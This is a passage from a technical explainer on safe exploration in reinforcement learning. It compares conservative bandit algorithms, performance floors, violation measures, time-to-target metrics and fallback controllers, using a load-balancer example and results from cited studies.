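R(T) = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_T).

Suppose the best possible policy for the load balancer answers 97% of requests on time, and treat the hourly figures in the two runs as expected performance. Run A's regret is then 67 points and run B's is 70. The regret of good learning algorithms grows roughly in proportion to √T, so over a hundred times as many rounds, total regret is about ten times as large and average regret per round is about a tenth as large.

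Low regret can still hide a poor start. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. They express this as a *cumulative floor*. If μ₀ is the incumbent's expected reward per round and α is the fraction that the operator is willing to lose, then at every time t

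V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₜ ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀.

For the website, α is 0.1.

### A conservative bandit algorithm, step by step

Wu and colleagues studied this floor in a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options and each choice affects only the reward that immediately follows. One of the options is the incumbent. In each round, their algorithm, Conservative UCB, takes four steps:

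1. For every option, it calculates a range that probably contains the option's average reward. The range narrows as data accumulates.
2. It proposes the option whose range has the highest upper end.
3. It adds up the lower ends of the ranges for all the choices made so far and for the proposed one. This gives a pessimistic total.
4. If the pessimistic total is at least (1 − α)tμ₀, it uses the proposed option. Otherwise it uses the incumbent.

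Suppose a timely answer earns 1 and a late one 0, the incumbent answers 90% of requests on time, and α is 10%. The incumbent earns 0.9 per request on average and the floor rises by 0.81, so each request it handles adds 0.09 to the surplus above the floor. An untried rule might answer a request late, which would reduce the surplus by 0.81. The algorithm therefore gives the first nine requests to the incumbent and can give the tenth to the untried rule. With α at 1%, the incumbent must handle the first 99 requests.

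The algorithm is often more cautious than the floor requires. With one alternative and 95% confidence, the simpler of Wu and colleagues' two formulas for the ranges keeps the lower end at zero until the algorithm has tried the alternative about 34 times, even if the alternative answers 90% of requests on time. Until then, the algorithm must send nine more requests to the incumbent before each exploratory request. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* confirms in a simulation that the loose ranges cause most of the regret added by the floor. A version of the algorithm that was given the true averages, and so could check the floor exactly, had almost the same regret as one with no floor.

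That paper replaces most of the pessimistic total with the rewards actually received, minus a margin for luck. When the favourite fails the check, the learner chooses the most promising option that passes, instead of going straight to the incumbent. Checking the floor only every so often lowers the regret further because the learner has time to make up for bad choices before the next check, but users who arrive between checks are exposed to those choices.

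### The price of the floor

The simplest way to meet a cumulative floor is to use the incumbent until the surplus can cover any plausible loss, and then learn without restriction. Wu and colleagues showed that this multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 11 in the load-balancer example. Conservative UCB alternates between the incumbent and exploration, and with K alternatives it only adds a term of order K/(αμ₀) to the regret, apart from a factor that grows logarithmically with time. Wu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, even if the floor applies only to the final total.

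Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, give a sharper result that also depends on how good the incumbent is. Let Δ₀ be the gap between the best policy and the incumbent. The best policy would beat the floor by αμ₀ + Δ₀ in every round. A learner exploring freely among A options for m rounds falls short of the best policy by roughly √(Am) in total. Its total deficit against the floor is therefore about

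√(Am) − m(αμ₀ + Δ₀).

This deficit rises at first, then falls as the learner improves, and its peak is A ÷ 4(αμ₀ + Δ₀). The incumbent has to supply enough surplus to cover the peak. Each round on the incumbent supplies αμ₀ and costs Δ₀ in regret, so the extra regret is of order

AΔ₀ ÷ [αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)].

The length of the run doesn't appear in this expression, so the loss from caution doesn't grow as the run gets longer. Yang and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The table compares the loss across four cases for an incumbent at 90%, with the smallest set to 1.

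| Best policy's on-time rate | α = 10% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 1 | 53 |
| 97% | 4.4 | 89 |

Tightening the floor from a 10% allowed shortfall to 1% increases the performance lost to caution at least twentyfold. The loss is smaller when the incumbent policy is nearly optimal, because the learner gives up little while using it, but the operator then has less to gain from learning.

These formulas are much better at showing how the performance lost to the guarantee changes than at predicting its size. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* gives an upper limit on how many rounds its algorithm will use the incumbent. With ten features describing each option, the best policy at 97%, α at 10% and plausible values for the other settings, that limit is over ten million.

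The floors so far apply to expected reward. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, Du, Wang and Huang (2020) guarantee with certainty that the reward actually received stays above the floor. Their algorithm adds up the rewards received so far, counts the next exploratory choice as zero, and explores only if the total would still be above the floor. The extra regret again doesn't grow with time. But the guarantee requires the incumbent to give a known, constant reward, or at least one that never falls below a known positive amount. A bank deposit, their example, meets this condition, but a load balancer's incumbent doesn't, because any single request it handles might be late.

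### Why queues make the guarantee harder

Returning to the incumbent always rebuilds the surplus in a bandit problem, but it may not in reinforcement learning, because the incumbent starts from whatever state the learner has left. If exploration has created a backlog, the incumbent's answers will be late until it clears, so the surplus may keep shrinking after the learner has stopped exploring. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, the first paper to analyse the problem in this setting, concludes that a learner must be especially careful about leaving the incumbent.

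Even stating the floor is difficult. A floor on each policy's long-run average ignores the time a policy takes to settle, which is when a backlog does its harm. A floor on the rewards received cannot be guaranteed when outcomes are random, because even the best policy can yield low rewards by chance. The average over every way training could have gone cannot be estimated accurately from a single run, though it would be a sensible quantity to use. The paper instead uses the expected reward of the particular sequence of policies that the learner chose, compared with using the incumbent from the beginning.

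To check that this floor is met, the algorithm keeps a set of models of the system that are consistent with the data, and evaluates each past policy under the model least favourable to it. It must also predict the loss from a new policy over the whole stretch of steps that policy will run. It limits each stretch to at most one step longer than the previous one so that it can calculate the worst case in advance.

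The number of steps the algorithm spends on the incumbent may grow in proportion to √T, whereas in bandits it barely grows or stays constant. Total regret still grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. If the task consists of separate episodes that all start from the same state, the number of episodes spent on the incumbent grows only logarithmically.

The paper tested the algorithm on a simulated stockroom, where the learner decided how many items to order each month. The incumbent policy earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Over 100 runs, the algorithm never fell below the floor at any of the values of α tested. A similar algorithm without this constraint fell below the floor repeatedly in the first 15,000 of the 70,000 steps, but learned faster.

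### What a cumulative floor permits

A learner can meet a cumulative floor and still fail its users completely for a while. With α at 10%, nine hours at the incumbent's level of 90% permit a tenth hour in which every answer is late, because nine hours at 90 add up to 810, the same total as ten hours at the floor of 81. The permitted outage also grows with the length of the run. After 648 hours at the incumbent's level, the service could be down for the remaining 72 hours of a 30-day month, ten times the error budget of 7.2 hours.

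Setting α to zero doesn't remove the problem, because the learner also builds up a surplus when it outperforms the incumbent. An incumbent at 90% accumulates 1,260 points over fourteen hours. A learner that runs at 97% for thirteen hours already has 1,261, so the constraint permits a total outage in the fourteenth.

The smallest α that a run would satisfy depends on whether the floor is cumulative or hourly. We assume the incumbent would have scored 90 in every hour.

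| Floor | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, checked every hour | 22.2% | 0.6% |
| Separate for each hour | 22.2% | 2.2% |

Run A's worst hour is its first, before it has built up any surplus, so both floors require the same α. Run B's two hours at 88% are each 2.2% below the incumbent. Good hours offset most of that loss, so the cumulative total is never more than 0.6% below the incumbent's.

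### A separate floor for every episode

Li and colleagues' floor applies to the expected reward of each episode's policy, so surpluses from earlier episodes cannot offset a later shortfall. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) goes further and applies a floor of (1 − α) times the incumbent's reward to every choice.

A learner with no surplus performance from earlier episodes can still explore by using the incumbent policy for only part of an episode. Li and colleagues' algorithm, StepMix, computes an *optimistic policy*, the one that would be best if every uncertain quantity turned out well. It builds candidates that follow the incumbent for different numbers of steps before switching to the optimistic policy, and calculates a pessimistic value for each. It then finds the candidate that meets the threshold with the fewest incumbent steps. The candidate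 with one fewer incumbent step falls short. StepMix mixes the two at the one step where they differ, so that the mixture's pessimistic value exactly equals the threshold.

For example, suppose the floor is 90, and the candidate that follows the incumbent for two steps has a pessimistic value of 91. With only one step on the incumbent, the value is 88. The mixture gives the bolder candidate a weight of

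(91 − 90) ÷ (91 − 88) = 1/3.

At the second step, StepMix therefore takes the optimistic action one time in three and the incumbent's action otherwise. If no candidate passes, it uses the incumbent for the whole episode. As data accumulates, the pessimistic values rise and StepMix uses the incumbent less, until it can use the optimistic policy throughout.

A simpler variant, EpsMix, picks either the incumbent or the optimistic policy at random and follows it for the whole episode. It meets the floor only on average over that choice, so some episodes run under a policy whose expected reward may be below the floor. StepMix also randomises, but between policies that differ in a single step, so an unlucky draw lowers the expected reward less.

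The extra regret from staying above the floor depends on κ, the distance between the incumbent's expected reward and the floor. It contains terms proportional to 1/κ² and 1/κ, so halving κ multiplies their total by between two and four. If the incumbent is exactly at the floor, there is no room to explore, so an operator with a threshold of 90% needs an incumbent that does better than 90%.

In tests on small random problems with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, StepMix and EpsMix reached the best policy without falling below the performance floor. An algorithm without this constraint fell below the floor in the early episodes. These problems match the theory's assumptions exactly, so the tests show that the algorithms work as designed but give little evidence of how they would perform in a real service.

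### When good periods cancel bad ones

Work on constrained Markov decision processes often reports *constraint violation*, the total amount by which performance missed a threshold θ over the whole run. Many papers use the signed total, which subtracts the good periods from the bad ones:

(θ − p₁) + (θ − p₂) + … + (θ − p_T).

With the threshold at 90, run A's signed total is −17 and run B's is −14. Both are negative, so both runs pass. Run A was still behind after nine hours and passes only because of its last three hours, so a shorter run of the same quality would have failed.

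The stricter measure adds up only the positive terms. For the two runs, this gives their shortfall areas, 37 and 6, although in the theory the formula applies to expected performance rather than the performance users received.

Lagrangian algorithms adjust a penalty as they learn, which tends to make performance swing around the threshold. The signed total of violations stays small however wide the swings are, because performance above the threshold cancels shortfalls below it. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) argue in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* that the signed total is the wrong measure wherever harm can't be averaged out, as in automated anaesthesia.

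The FlexDOME algorithm aims above the threshold by a safety margin that starts large and shrinks as the estimates improve. The margin must shrink no faster than the errors it covers, because a generous margin in one episode can't make up for a breach in another. FlexDOME also damps the swings so that the policy in use settles down. Some earlier methods guarantee only that the average of all the policies is good, so disruptions like run B's could recur indefinitely.

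The table shows how the two totals grow with the number of episodes T, ignoring logarithmic factors, for three of the methods that Zuo and colleagues compare. Regret here also counts only positive terms, because an unsafe policy can earn more than the best safe one, and that excess would otherwise cancel losses in other episodes.

| Method | Regret | Violation | Policy in use settles |
|---|---|---|---|
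| OptAug-CMDP | √T | √T | not proved |
| UOpt-RPGP | T^(6/7) | T^(6/7) | yes |
| FlexDOME | T^(5/6) | nearly constant | yes |

Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(5/6) is 100,000, so the near-constant violation comes with a much weaker guarantee on how fast the learner improves, though constants could change the comparison in practice. Using FlexDOME doesn't require knowing a safe policy in advance, but it does require knowing how far above the threshold some policy can get.

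Experiments suggest that most of the violation comes early. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) tested methods for choosing between controllers for a simulated drone, averaging ten runs of each. The rival methods took about 10,000 episodes to settle and incurred more than half of their total violation in that time, while the paper's own method settled within 1,000. For an operator whose users arrive during the first thousand episodes, this difference matters more than the growth rates.

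### What each guarantee says about time below threshold

None of these totals measures time below the threshold, but some of them limit it. If the best policy scores 97 and the threshold is 90, every hour below the threshold adds more than 7 points of regret. Run A had a regret of 67, so it could have spent at most nine hours below the threshold, and it spent three. If regret grows as √T, the share of time below the threshold shrinks towards zero, but the number of hours below it can keep growing.

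| Guarantee | Limit on time below threshold |
|---|---|
| Regret of at most R | R ÷ (best policy's performance − threshold) |
| Cumulative floor | none, if the floor is below the threshold |
| Limit on signed violation | none |
| Violation without cancelling, at most S | at most S ÷ x periods at x or more points below |
| Floor at the threshold in every episode | no episode below, in expectation |

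If the incumbent performs at 90% and α is 10%, a learner could meet the cumulative floor by staying at 81% for the whole run. A limit on total violation, where hours above the threshold don't offset hours below it, is much more useful, but it still permits any number of very shallow failures. A limit of 37 points, for example, allows at most three hours at ten or more points below the threshold, or 370 hours at a tenth of a point below.

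*Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) directly limits the *handicap*, the number of times a learner picks an option whose success rate is below a required level. The learner discards an option once its failures make it sufficiently more likely to be unsafe than safe. Suppose the required rate is 90%, and the operator wants to keep options that succeed at least 95% of the time, accepting a 10% chance of discarding any one of them. An option that succeeds 70% of the time then lasts for about 14 to 18 tries on average, and one at exactly 90% lasts for about 111 to 145. The expected handicap stays below a constant however long training lasts. This is possible because the learner only has to remove unsafe options, which takes far fewer trials than finding the best one. The method is for bandits, so it doesn't count users delayed by a backlog that a discarded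 option left.

All these guarantees except the floor on received rewards concern expected performance, so a policy exactly at a 90% floor can still fall below 90% in nearly half of all hours by chance. With a thousand independent requests an hour, reducing that to about 1% of hours would require a floor of about 92%, and the incumbent would have to perform above that floor.

### Assumptions that live services break

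The proofs usually assume that the incumbent's expected reward is known, because the incumbent has been in service for a long time. Wu and colleagues' algorithm can instead estimate this reward during learning, with hardly any change to the regret bound. It uses the upper end of the reward's estimated range wherever a high value would make the floor stricter. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* does something similar by reweighting records from other policies, provided that all the policies the learner might use overlap enough in the actions they take.

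A more serious problem is that the incumbent's performance changes with conditions. Suppose the records show an average of 90%, the floor is fixed at 81%, and a surge cuts the incumbent's performance to 70%. For each hour the incumbent runs during the surge, the algorithm adds 9 points to its calculated surplus while the true surplus falls by 11. The algorithm may then start exploring during the surge, based on a surplus that doesn't exist.

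Some proofs do allow rewards to change arbitrarily. Wu and colleagues give one for bandits, though it still holds the incumbent's reward constant. Its added regret depends on the square of 1/(αμ₀), which raises that factor from 11 to 123 in the load-balancer example. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) lets the losses change from one episode to the next. Its algorithm mixes the learner's policy with a baseline policy, and the regret bound includes a separate term that grows with the total weight on the baseline. The paper assumes that the constraints are drawn from a fixed distribution, but in a load balancer the constraint is on the share of late answers, which shifts with traffic.

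The model must also be of the right type. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* assumes that expected reward is a weighted sum of known features. If that assumption is wrong, the range of plausible weights may exclude the truth, and the pessimistic total may be too high. StepMix avoids this assumption by treating every state separately, which is practical only when there are few states. Its regret bound grows with the number of states, and ten machines with queues of 0 to 20 requests each have about 17 trillion combinations of queue lengths.

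StepMix also needs every episode to start from the same state, whereas a load balancer starts each hour with the queues left over from the previous one. The algorithm in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* doesn't have this requirement, but it assumes that under every policy the system can get from any state to any other in a finite time on average. A policy that lets the queues grow without limit breaks that assumption.

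## Measuring learning speed together with safety

Keeping performance above a floor usually slows learning, and an operator needs to know by how much. Regret adds up the performance lost during training, but it doesn't show when performance reached a given level. *Time to target* is how long training takes to reach a chosen level. The target is often higher than the service threshold. If the incumbent already answers 92% of requests on time, an operator might train a replacement only in the hope of reaching 95%.

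Time to target is separate from time below threshold. A learner that answers 91% of requests on time for a month stays above a 90% threshold without reaching a 95% target. Run A reaches 95% in its fifth hour and is below 90% only in its first three hours. Run B does not reach 95% in its twelve hours.

### When a target counts as reached

With a target of 90%, the answer for run B depends on the rule.

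| Rule for reaching 90% | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| First hour at 90% or above | hour 4 | hour 1 |
| First of two such hours in a row | hour 4 | hour 7 |
| First of three such hours in a row | hour 4 | hour 10 |
| Stays there until the run ends | hour 4 | hour 10 |

The first rule makes run B look faster, although run B falls back below 90% four times. The result under the last rule depends on when the operator stops measuring, since run B would no longer succeed if it scored 89% in a thirteenth hour. The operator can avoid both problems by setting a holding period before training.

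*CRAX* avoids choosing a target by measuring *reward efficiency*, which is average performance over the whole run divided by the best final performance among the algorithms compared. An algorithm that improves early scores higher than one that catches up at the end. But runs A and B both score 0.94 when their averages are divided by run A's final performance of 97. Reward efficiency is useful for comparing learners across many tasks, but an operator can't use it to determine when the service will be good enough.

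### Steps, hours and users

Researchers usually measure training time in steps, which makes comparisons independent of the computer, but the same number of steps can take very different amounts of real time. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated robots to walk. Eight million steps would take about 111 hours on a physical version of either of the first two robots, while 16 million would take 44 hours on the third, because its controller acts five times as often.

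Computing time is a separate measure of learning speed. On one *CRAX* task, PPO finished 500 million steps in 13 minutes, while SAC, which reuses stored experience, took 41 minutes. This difference matters less on a live service, because the learner has to wait for real requests.

Operators naturally plan in hours, but exposure is more naturally measured in requests or distinct users. Run A reaches 95% in its fifth hour, so at 1,000 requests an hour it has handled 5,000 requests by the end of that hour. If its first three hours fell at night, with 100 requests each and the same percentages, the total would be 2,300. In practice, the lower traffic would also give the learner less data, so it might need more hours to reach the target.

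### Runs that never get there

When a run is *censored*, it ends before reaching its target, so we know only that its time to target is longer than the run. Suppose three of five twelve-hour runs reach the target after 4, 5 and 6 hours and the other two do not reach it. Dropping the unfinished runs gives an average of 5 hours, which ignores the 40% of runs that failed. The median of all five is 6 hours, however long the other two would have taken. Counting each unfinished run as twelve hours gives a lower bound of 7.8 hours on the mean.

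If an operator stops training when the error budget runs out, the runs that end early are the ones going badly. Standard methods for censored data usually assume that the reason for stopping is unrelated to how long the run would have taken. That assumption fails here, so the operator should report the stopped runs separately as failures and give their number next to the time to target.

### Measuring a head start

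Live training often begins with a policy already trained elsewhere. Researchers in transfer learning, the study of how knowledge from one task helps with another, measure the benefit of this earlier training by the reduction in time to target and by the *jumpstart*, the improvement in initial performance.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, adapted these measures to safety. Their *safety jump-start* is how much closer the learner begins to its cost limit, compared with one that starts from scratch. If d is the limit, C₀ is the initial expected cost when starting from scratch, and C₁ is the initial expected cost with the head start, it equals

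C₀ − max(C₁, d).

Reducing the cost below the limit does not improve the score. The *difference in time to safety* is how many fewer interactions the learner needs to become safe because of the head start. For learners that are safe throughout training, Yang and colleagues instead compare the initial reward and the time needed to reach the best performance.

Suppose run A began from scratch and run B began with a policy from a simulator. In the first hour, 30% of run A's answers are late and 9% of run B's, with a limit of 10%. The ordinary jumpstart is 21 points and the safety jumpstart is 20. If one hour within the limit counts as safe, run B becomes safe three hours sooner than run A. If the learner has to stay within the limit from then on, run A takes three hours to become safe and run B takes nine, so run B is six hours slower.

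Yang and colleagues tested a learner that hands control to a separately trained "guide" after its first unsafe step in an episode. In three simulated navigation tasks, with ten seeds each, the learner's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. In the hardest task, two algorithms that started from scratch never became safe, so their time to safety is censored. The comparison excludes the guide's training, which took place in a controlled setting that allowed unsafe actions. Excluding it is reasonable when counting harm to users, but an operator comparing total training time should include it, or divide it among the tasks that share the guide.

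### Failures before success

Daneshmand and colleagues combine learning speed and safety in one measure, *falls-to-success*, the number of times a robot falls during training before its performance reaches a target and stays there. They smooth the reward curve with a moving average, which must stay at or above the target for a full window, about 5% of the run.

The SafeExplorer algorithm modifies PPO for training in which a separate recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region around its upright posture. The region grows during training. When updating the policy, the algorithm doesn't treat the controller's actions as the learner's own. The learner imitates only the controller's actions that led to a successful recovery.

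Each algorithm ran with ten seeds on each robot. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, Ant has four legs, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot. The number of falls before the target is an average over the middle half of the successful seeds, while the whole-run figures are averages over all ten seeds.

| Robot | Target reward | Seeds that reached it | Falls before target | Falls in whole run | PPO's falls in whole run |
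|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,800 | 3 of 10 | 27 | 15 | 3,899 |
| Ant | 2,250 | 10 of 10 | 24 | 866 | 37,600 |
| Go1 | 4,500 | 10 of 10 | 154 | 830 | 17,458 |

None of the five rival algorithms reached the Ant target on any seed. On Go1, PPO reached the target on five seeds. On HalfCheetah, a rival that penalises the learner whenever the recovery controller steps in reached the target on five seeds, compared with three for SafeExplorer. However, those five runs had 80 to 698 falls each, while SafeExplorer's runs had 11 to 47.

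Daneshmand and colleagues treat unsuccessful seeds as censored. They report how many seeds succeeded and calculate a lower bound on falls that includes the unsuccessful ones. Scoring each failed run by its total falls would make a robot that never moved and never fell look like the safest learner.

The results depend on both the holding rule and the target level. Without the holding rule, PPO would have succeeded on all ten Go1 seeds instead of five, and SafeExplorer's falls before the target would have dropped from 154 to 120. With a HalfCheetah target of 2,400, half the official one, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded on every seed with about one fall, while SafeExplorer succeeded on nine seeds with about eight falls. The paper reports results for seven targets per robot.

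Falls-to-success also does not count falls after the agent reaches the target. SafeExplorer typically reached the Ant target after 24 falls but averaged 866 falls over the whole run, so an operator who kept training would have seen most of the falls after reaching the target.

During their own training, the recovery controllers fell 168 times for HalfCheetah, 17,723 times for Ant and 5,469 times for Go1. If these falls are excluded, SafeExplorer had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than PPO, respectively. Adding them all to a single training run reduces those ratios to 21, 2.0 and 2.8. The larger ratios are relevant if the recovery controller learns in a simulator, where its falls hurt nobody, and the smaller ones if it has to learn on the real system.

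For the load balancer, the equivalent measure is the number of hours below 90% before the run reaches 95%. It is 3 for run A and at least 4 for run B, so run A does better no matter how run B might have continued. The comparison is unresolved by shortfall area, because run A accumulates 37 point-hours before reaching 95%, while run B accumulates at least 6 and could end up above or below 37.

### Dominance

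One result *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Whether run A or run B dominates depends on how the operator measures speed and harm.

| Measure of speed | Harm measured by hours below 90% | Harm measured by shortfall area |
|---|---|---|
| First hour at 90% | neither | run B |
| First hour at 95% | run A | neither |

Like the threshold, the measures therefore have to be fixed before the run.

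Dominance helps discard bad options without deciding how to weigh speed against safety. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) applied it to a learner that explores by adding random variation to a safe policy's actions. With medium variation, the learner dominated rival risk-sensitive methods, and with high variation it dominated an evolutionary search method.

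### Drawing the trade-off curve

A *trade-off curve* shows the least harm achievable at each learning speed. To draw one, an operator varies how cautious the learner is, does several complete training runs at each setting, and plots harm against time to target. The curve joins the settings that no other setting improves on in one measure without doing worse in the other. Runs that never reach the target need to be shown separately on the plot, because leaving them out would make very cautious settings look faster than they are.

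The degree of caution could be the share of traffic used for exploration, the limit on expected cost, or the margin for uncertainty. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin for uncertainty. Its learner switches to a trusted policy when the cost so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the cost to come, reaches the limit. The forecast is the predicted future cost plus λ times the model's uncertainty. Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 15, the predicted future cost is 6 and the total uncertainty is 3. With λ at 1, the total is 24 and the learner continues. With λ at 2, it is 27 and the trusted policy takes over. The paper's safety guarantee requires a particular, fairly large λ, so an operator who lowers it to speed up learning loses the guarantee.

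The curve need not be straight. *CRAX* trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35 and found that tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than loosening it to 35 gained. That experiment compared finished policies, but for live training the plot has to show harm during training. *SHAPO* (2026) does this by plotting return against cost rate for four algorithms with and without its modification. On a task that required reaching a goal while avoiding hazards, the modification lowered the safest algorithm's cost rate without reducing its return. Such an improvement moves the curve itself, whereas changing the caution setting only moves an algorithm to another point on it.

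*CRAX* compares the reward efficiency and safety violations of four algorithms during training. P3O, which penalises costs above the limit, had the highest average reward efficiency, at 0.59, but also exceeded the limit most on nearly every task where violations occurred. PPO-Lagrangian and a version that damps swings in the cost penalty had similar efficiencies, 0.51 and 0.48, but the damped version exceeded the limit less on every task where either exceeded it. On the humanoid speed-limit task, the only algorithm that stayed within the limit throughout training barely learned.

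### The exchange rate inside a combined score

A single score makes ranking easy, but it fixes how much harm a given gain in speed is worth. Suppose an operator scores each run as the hour in which it reaches 90% and holds it for three hours, plus w times its shortfall area, with lower scores better. Run A scores 4 + 37w and run B scores 10 + 6w, so A ranks first only if w is below 6/31, or about 0.19. Run A reaches the target six hours sooner but has 310 more excess late answers, so ranking it first means accepting about 52 extra late answers for each hour saved. Operators could reasonably disagree about that tradeoff, and the final score alone doesn't show which w the operator chose.

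*Recovery RL* (2020) used the ratio of successful attempts to safety violations, and tuned the competing algorithms to do well on it. A learner with ten successes and one violation has the same ratio as one with a thousand successes and a hundred violations, although the second does a hundred times as much harm. The ratio is also undefined when there are no violations. For one task, the paper also plotted total successes and total violations separately, which removes the ambiguity.

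*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of tests based on business planning problems, discards dominated algorithms, scales reward and violation to run from 0 to 1, and finds the best remaining algorithm at each of 101 weightings of reward against violation. This shows whether an algorithm is best at most plausible weightings or only at one. However, the paper acknowledges that the scaling can shrink large differences in violations. If the scale runs from the best algorithm to the worst, adding one extremely unsafe algorithm makes all the others look about equally safe.

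### When caution prolongs the harm

Slower exploration usually does less harm per hour, but it can do more harm in total if the service stays poor until learning is complete. Suppose a load balancer needs 1,200 exploratory requests to learn a good policy. Until then, its half-trained policy causes 20 excess late answers an hour, and exploring with x requests an hour causes another x²/500 through queues. The total is

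(1,200 ÷ x) × (20 + x²/500).

| Exploratory requests per hour | Hours of learning | Excess late answers per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 48 | 21 | 1,020 |
| 50 | 24 | 25 | 600 |
| 100 | 12 | 40 | 480 |
| 200 | 6 | 100 | 600 |

The most cautious setting has the lowest hourly harm but the highest total harm. The total is highest only because the half-trained policy also handles ordinary requests. If a good incumbent policy handled them instead, the 20 late answers an hour would disappear and the total would be 2.4x, so slower exploration would always do less harm. Before choosing a slower setting, an operator should find out how much of the harm comes from exploring and how much from serving users with a half-trained policy.

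A robot that can't yet balance has no such incumbent. On Go1, Daneshmand and colleagues gave CPO a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, but it finished at 0.96. Over the whole run, the robot fell 37,364 times under CPO, more than twice as often as under PPO, which had no limit. CPO also earned only about a tenth of PPO's reward. A fall ends the episode, so a robot that keeps falling early also starts more episodes in the same number of steps. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute the failure to CPO penalising falls only after they happen. However, they ran CPO largely on default settings, so poor tuning may have contributed.

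Avoiding failures can also speed up learning, since a failure cuts short the experience the learner needs. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) first trained a model to predict failures, then used it to block risky actions while a robot learned a new task. A simulated four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as with ordinary training, and learned faster and more steadily. On a harder task, turning a cube with a robotic hand, the hand dropped the cube least often with this method but performed worse than with unrestricted training, which the researchers attributed to too much caution.

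Too much caution can also leave the learner dependent on its protection. When Yang and colleagues let only the guide act during training, the guide kept the cost within the limit, but the learner never found a policy that was both safe and near-optimal. An operator in that position would have a safe training record but no policy ready to replace the guide.

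## Fallback controllers: protection during learning and its price

A *fallback controller* is a simple, trusted policy that takes over when the learner brings the system into or near trouble. Conservative algorithms decide whether to explore by adding up past and predicted rewards. A fallback controller instead responds to the current state of the system, such as the length of a queue, so it is easy to add to an existing learner. But the learner gets no practice while the fallback is in control, which can slow or even stop learning.

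### A load balancer with a fallback

Mao and colleagues wanted their load balancer to stay stable, which requires requests to arrive more slowly than the machines can process them. The load balancer can't measure this directly, so they used the longest queue as a proxy. Their system works as follows:

1. While every queue holds fewer than 100 requests, the learner chooses the machine and the time limit for each request.
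2. When a queue reaches 100, the fallback takes over. It sends each request to the shortest queue and never sends duplicates.
3. The fallback stays in control until all the queues are empty.
4. The learner incurs an extra penalty for as long as the fallback is in control.

The learner tries to minimise the sum, over all decisions, of

(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) × (Mᵢ + 500Fᵢ),

where tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁ is the time since the previous decision, Mᵢ is the number of unfinished requests, and Fᵢ is 1 if the fallback is in control and 0 otherwise. One second under the fallback therefore costs as much as 500 extra requests waiting for that second.

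The penalty is necessary because the shortest-queue rule earns better rewards than the random choices of an untrained policy. Without it, the learner would learn to trigger the fallback by overloading a queue as fast as possible, and it could get stuck doing that. Once the learner stops triggering the fallback, the penalty disappears and the reward depends only on waiting time.

A trained policy explores little, so it adapts poorly when traffic changes. Mao and colleagues treated repeated takeovers by the fallback after a long quiet period as a sign that traffic had changed. If the fallback had been inactive for 500,000 decisions, each new violation of the queue limit raised a setting that controlled how randomly the learner acted by 1, up to 10. The setting then fell by 0.0001 per decision, so going from 10 to zero took 100,000 decisions. They doubted that these hand-picked rules would work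 elsewhere, partly because exploration can itself cause violations.

They tested the system on ten simulated machines of different speeds and made three sudden changes: the share of small requests rose, then the arrival rate doubled, and then the machines swapped speeds. After each change, the existing policy soon let a queue grow past 100, and the fallback took over. The longest queue stayed below 300. In the main results, response time stayed below the 100-millisecond limit throughout, but according to an appendix it rarely exceeded that limit early in training, so there may have been a few violations.

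Without the fallback, the learner sent too many duplicates and chose machines badly. Response times grew out of control within the first 1% of the experiment.

The protected learner eventually cut response times by 9.8% on the first workload and 11.5% on the third, compared with the best fixed rule for each. The fallback alone was poor at the 90th percentile because it never sent duplicates. A mediocre policy can therefore be a good fallback, as long as it reliably drains the queues.

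### Does the restriction rule out the best policy?

Mao and colleagues modify the original problem so that a system that enters a set of forbidden states, B, stays there forever with a reward of minus infinity. They prove that if the best policy for the original problem has zero probability of ever entering B, it is also the best policy for the modified problem, because the modification leaves that policy's value unchanged and can't raise the value of any other.

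The load balancer doesn't strictly meet this condition. Requests in the experiment arrived at random, and even an enormous burst had a tiny chance of occurring, so no policy could guarantee that every queue would stay below 100. This matters little if the best policy almost never reaches the limit, but if the best policy regularly lets a fast machine's queue reach 120, a limit of 100 will steer the learner towards a worse policy. The theorem also assumes a permanent trap instead of the temporary takeover and finite penalty, and it doesn't show how quickly a learner will find the best policy.

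*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result that doesn't require the unrestricted best policy to be safe. Its *safety filter* replaces an action only if the action could take the system outside the largest set of states in which it can remain safe forever. The paper proves that the system never fails during training with this filter, and that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems still converges. The resulting policy, used with the same filter, is as good in the long run as the best policy that never fails. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, filtered training had no violations, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training.

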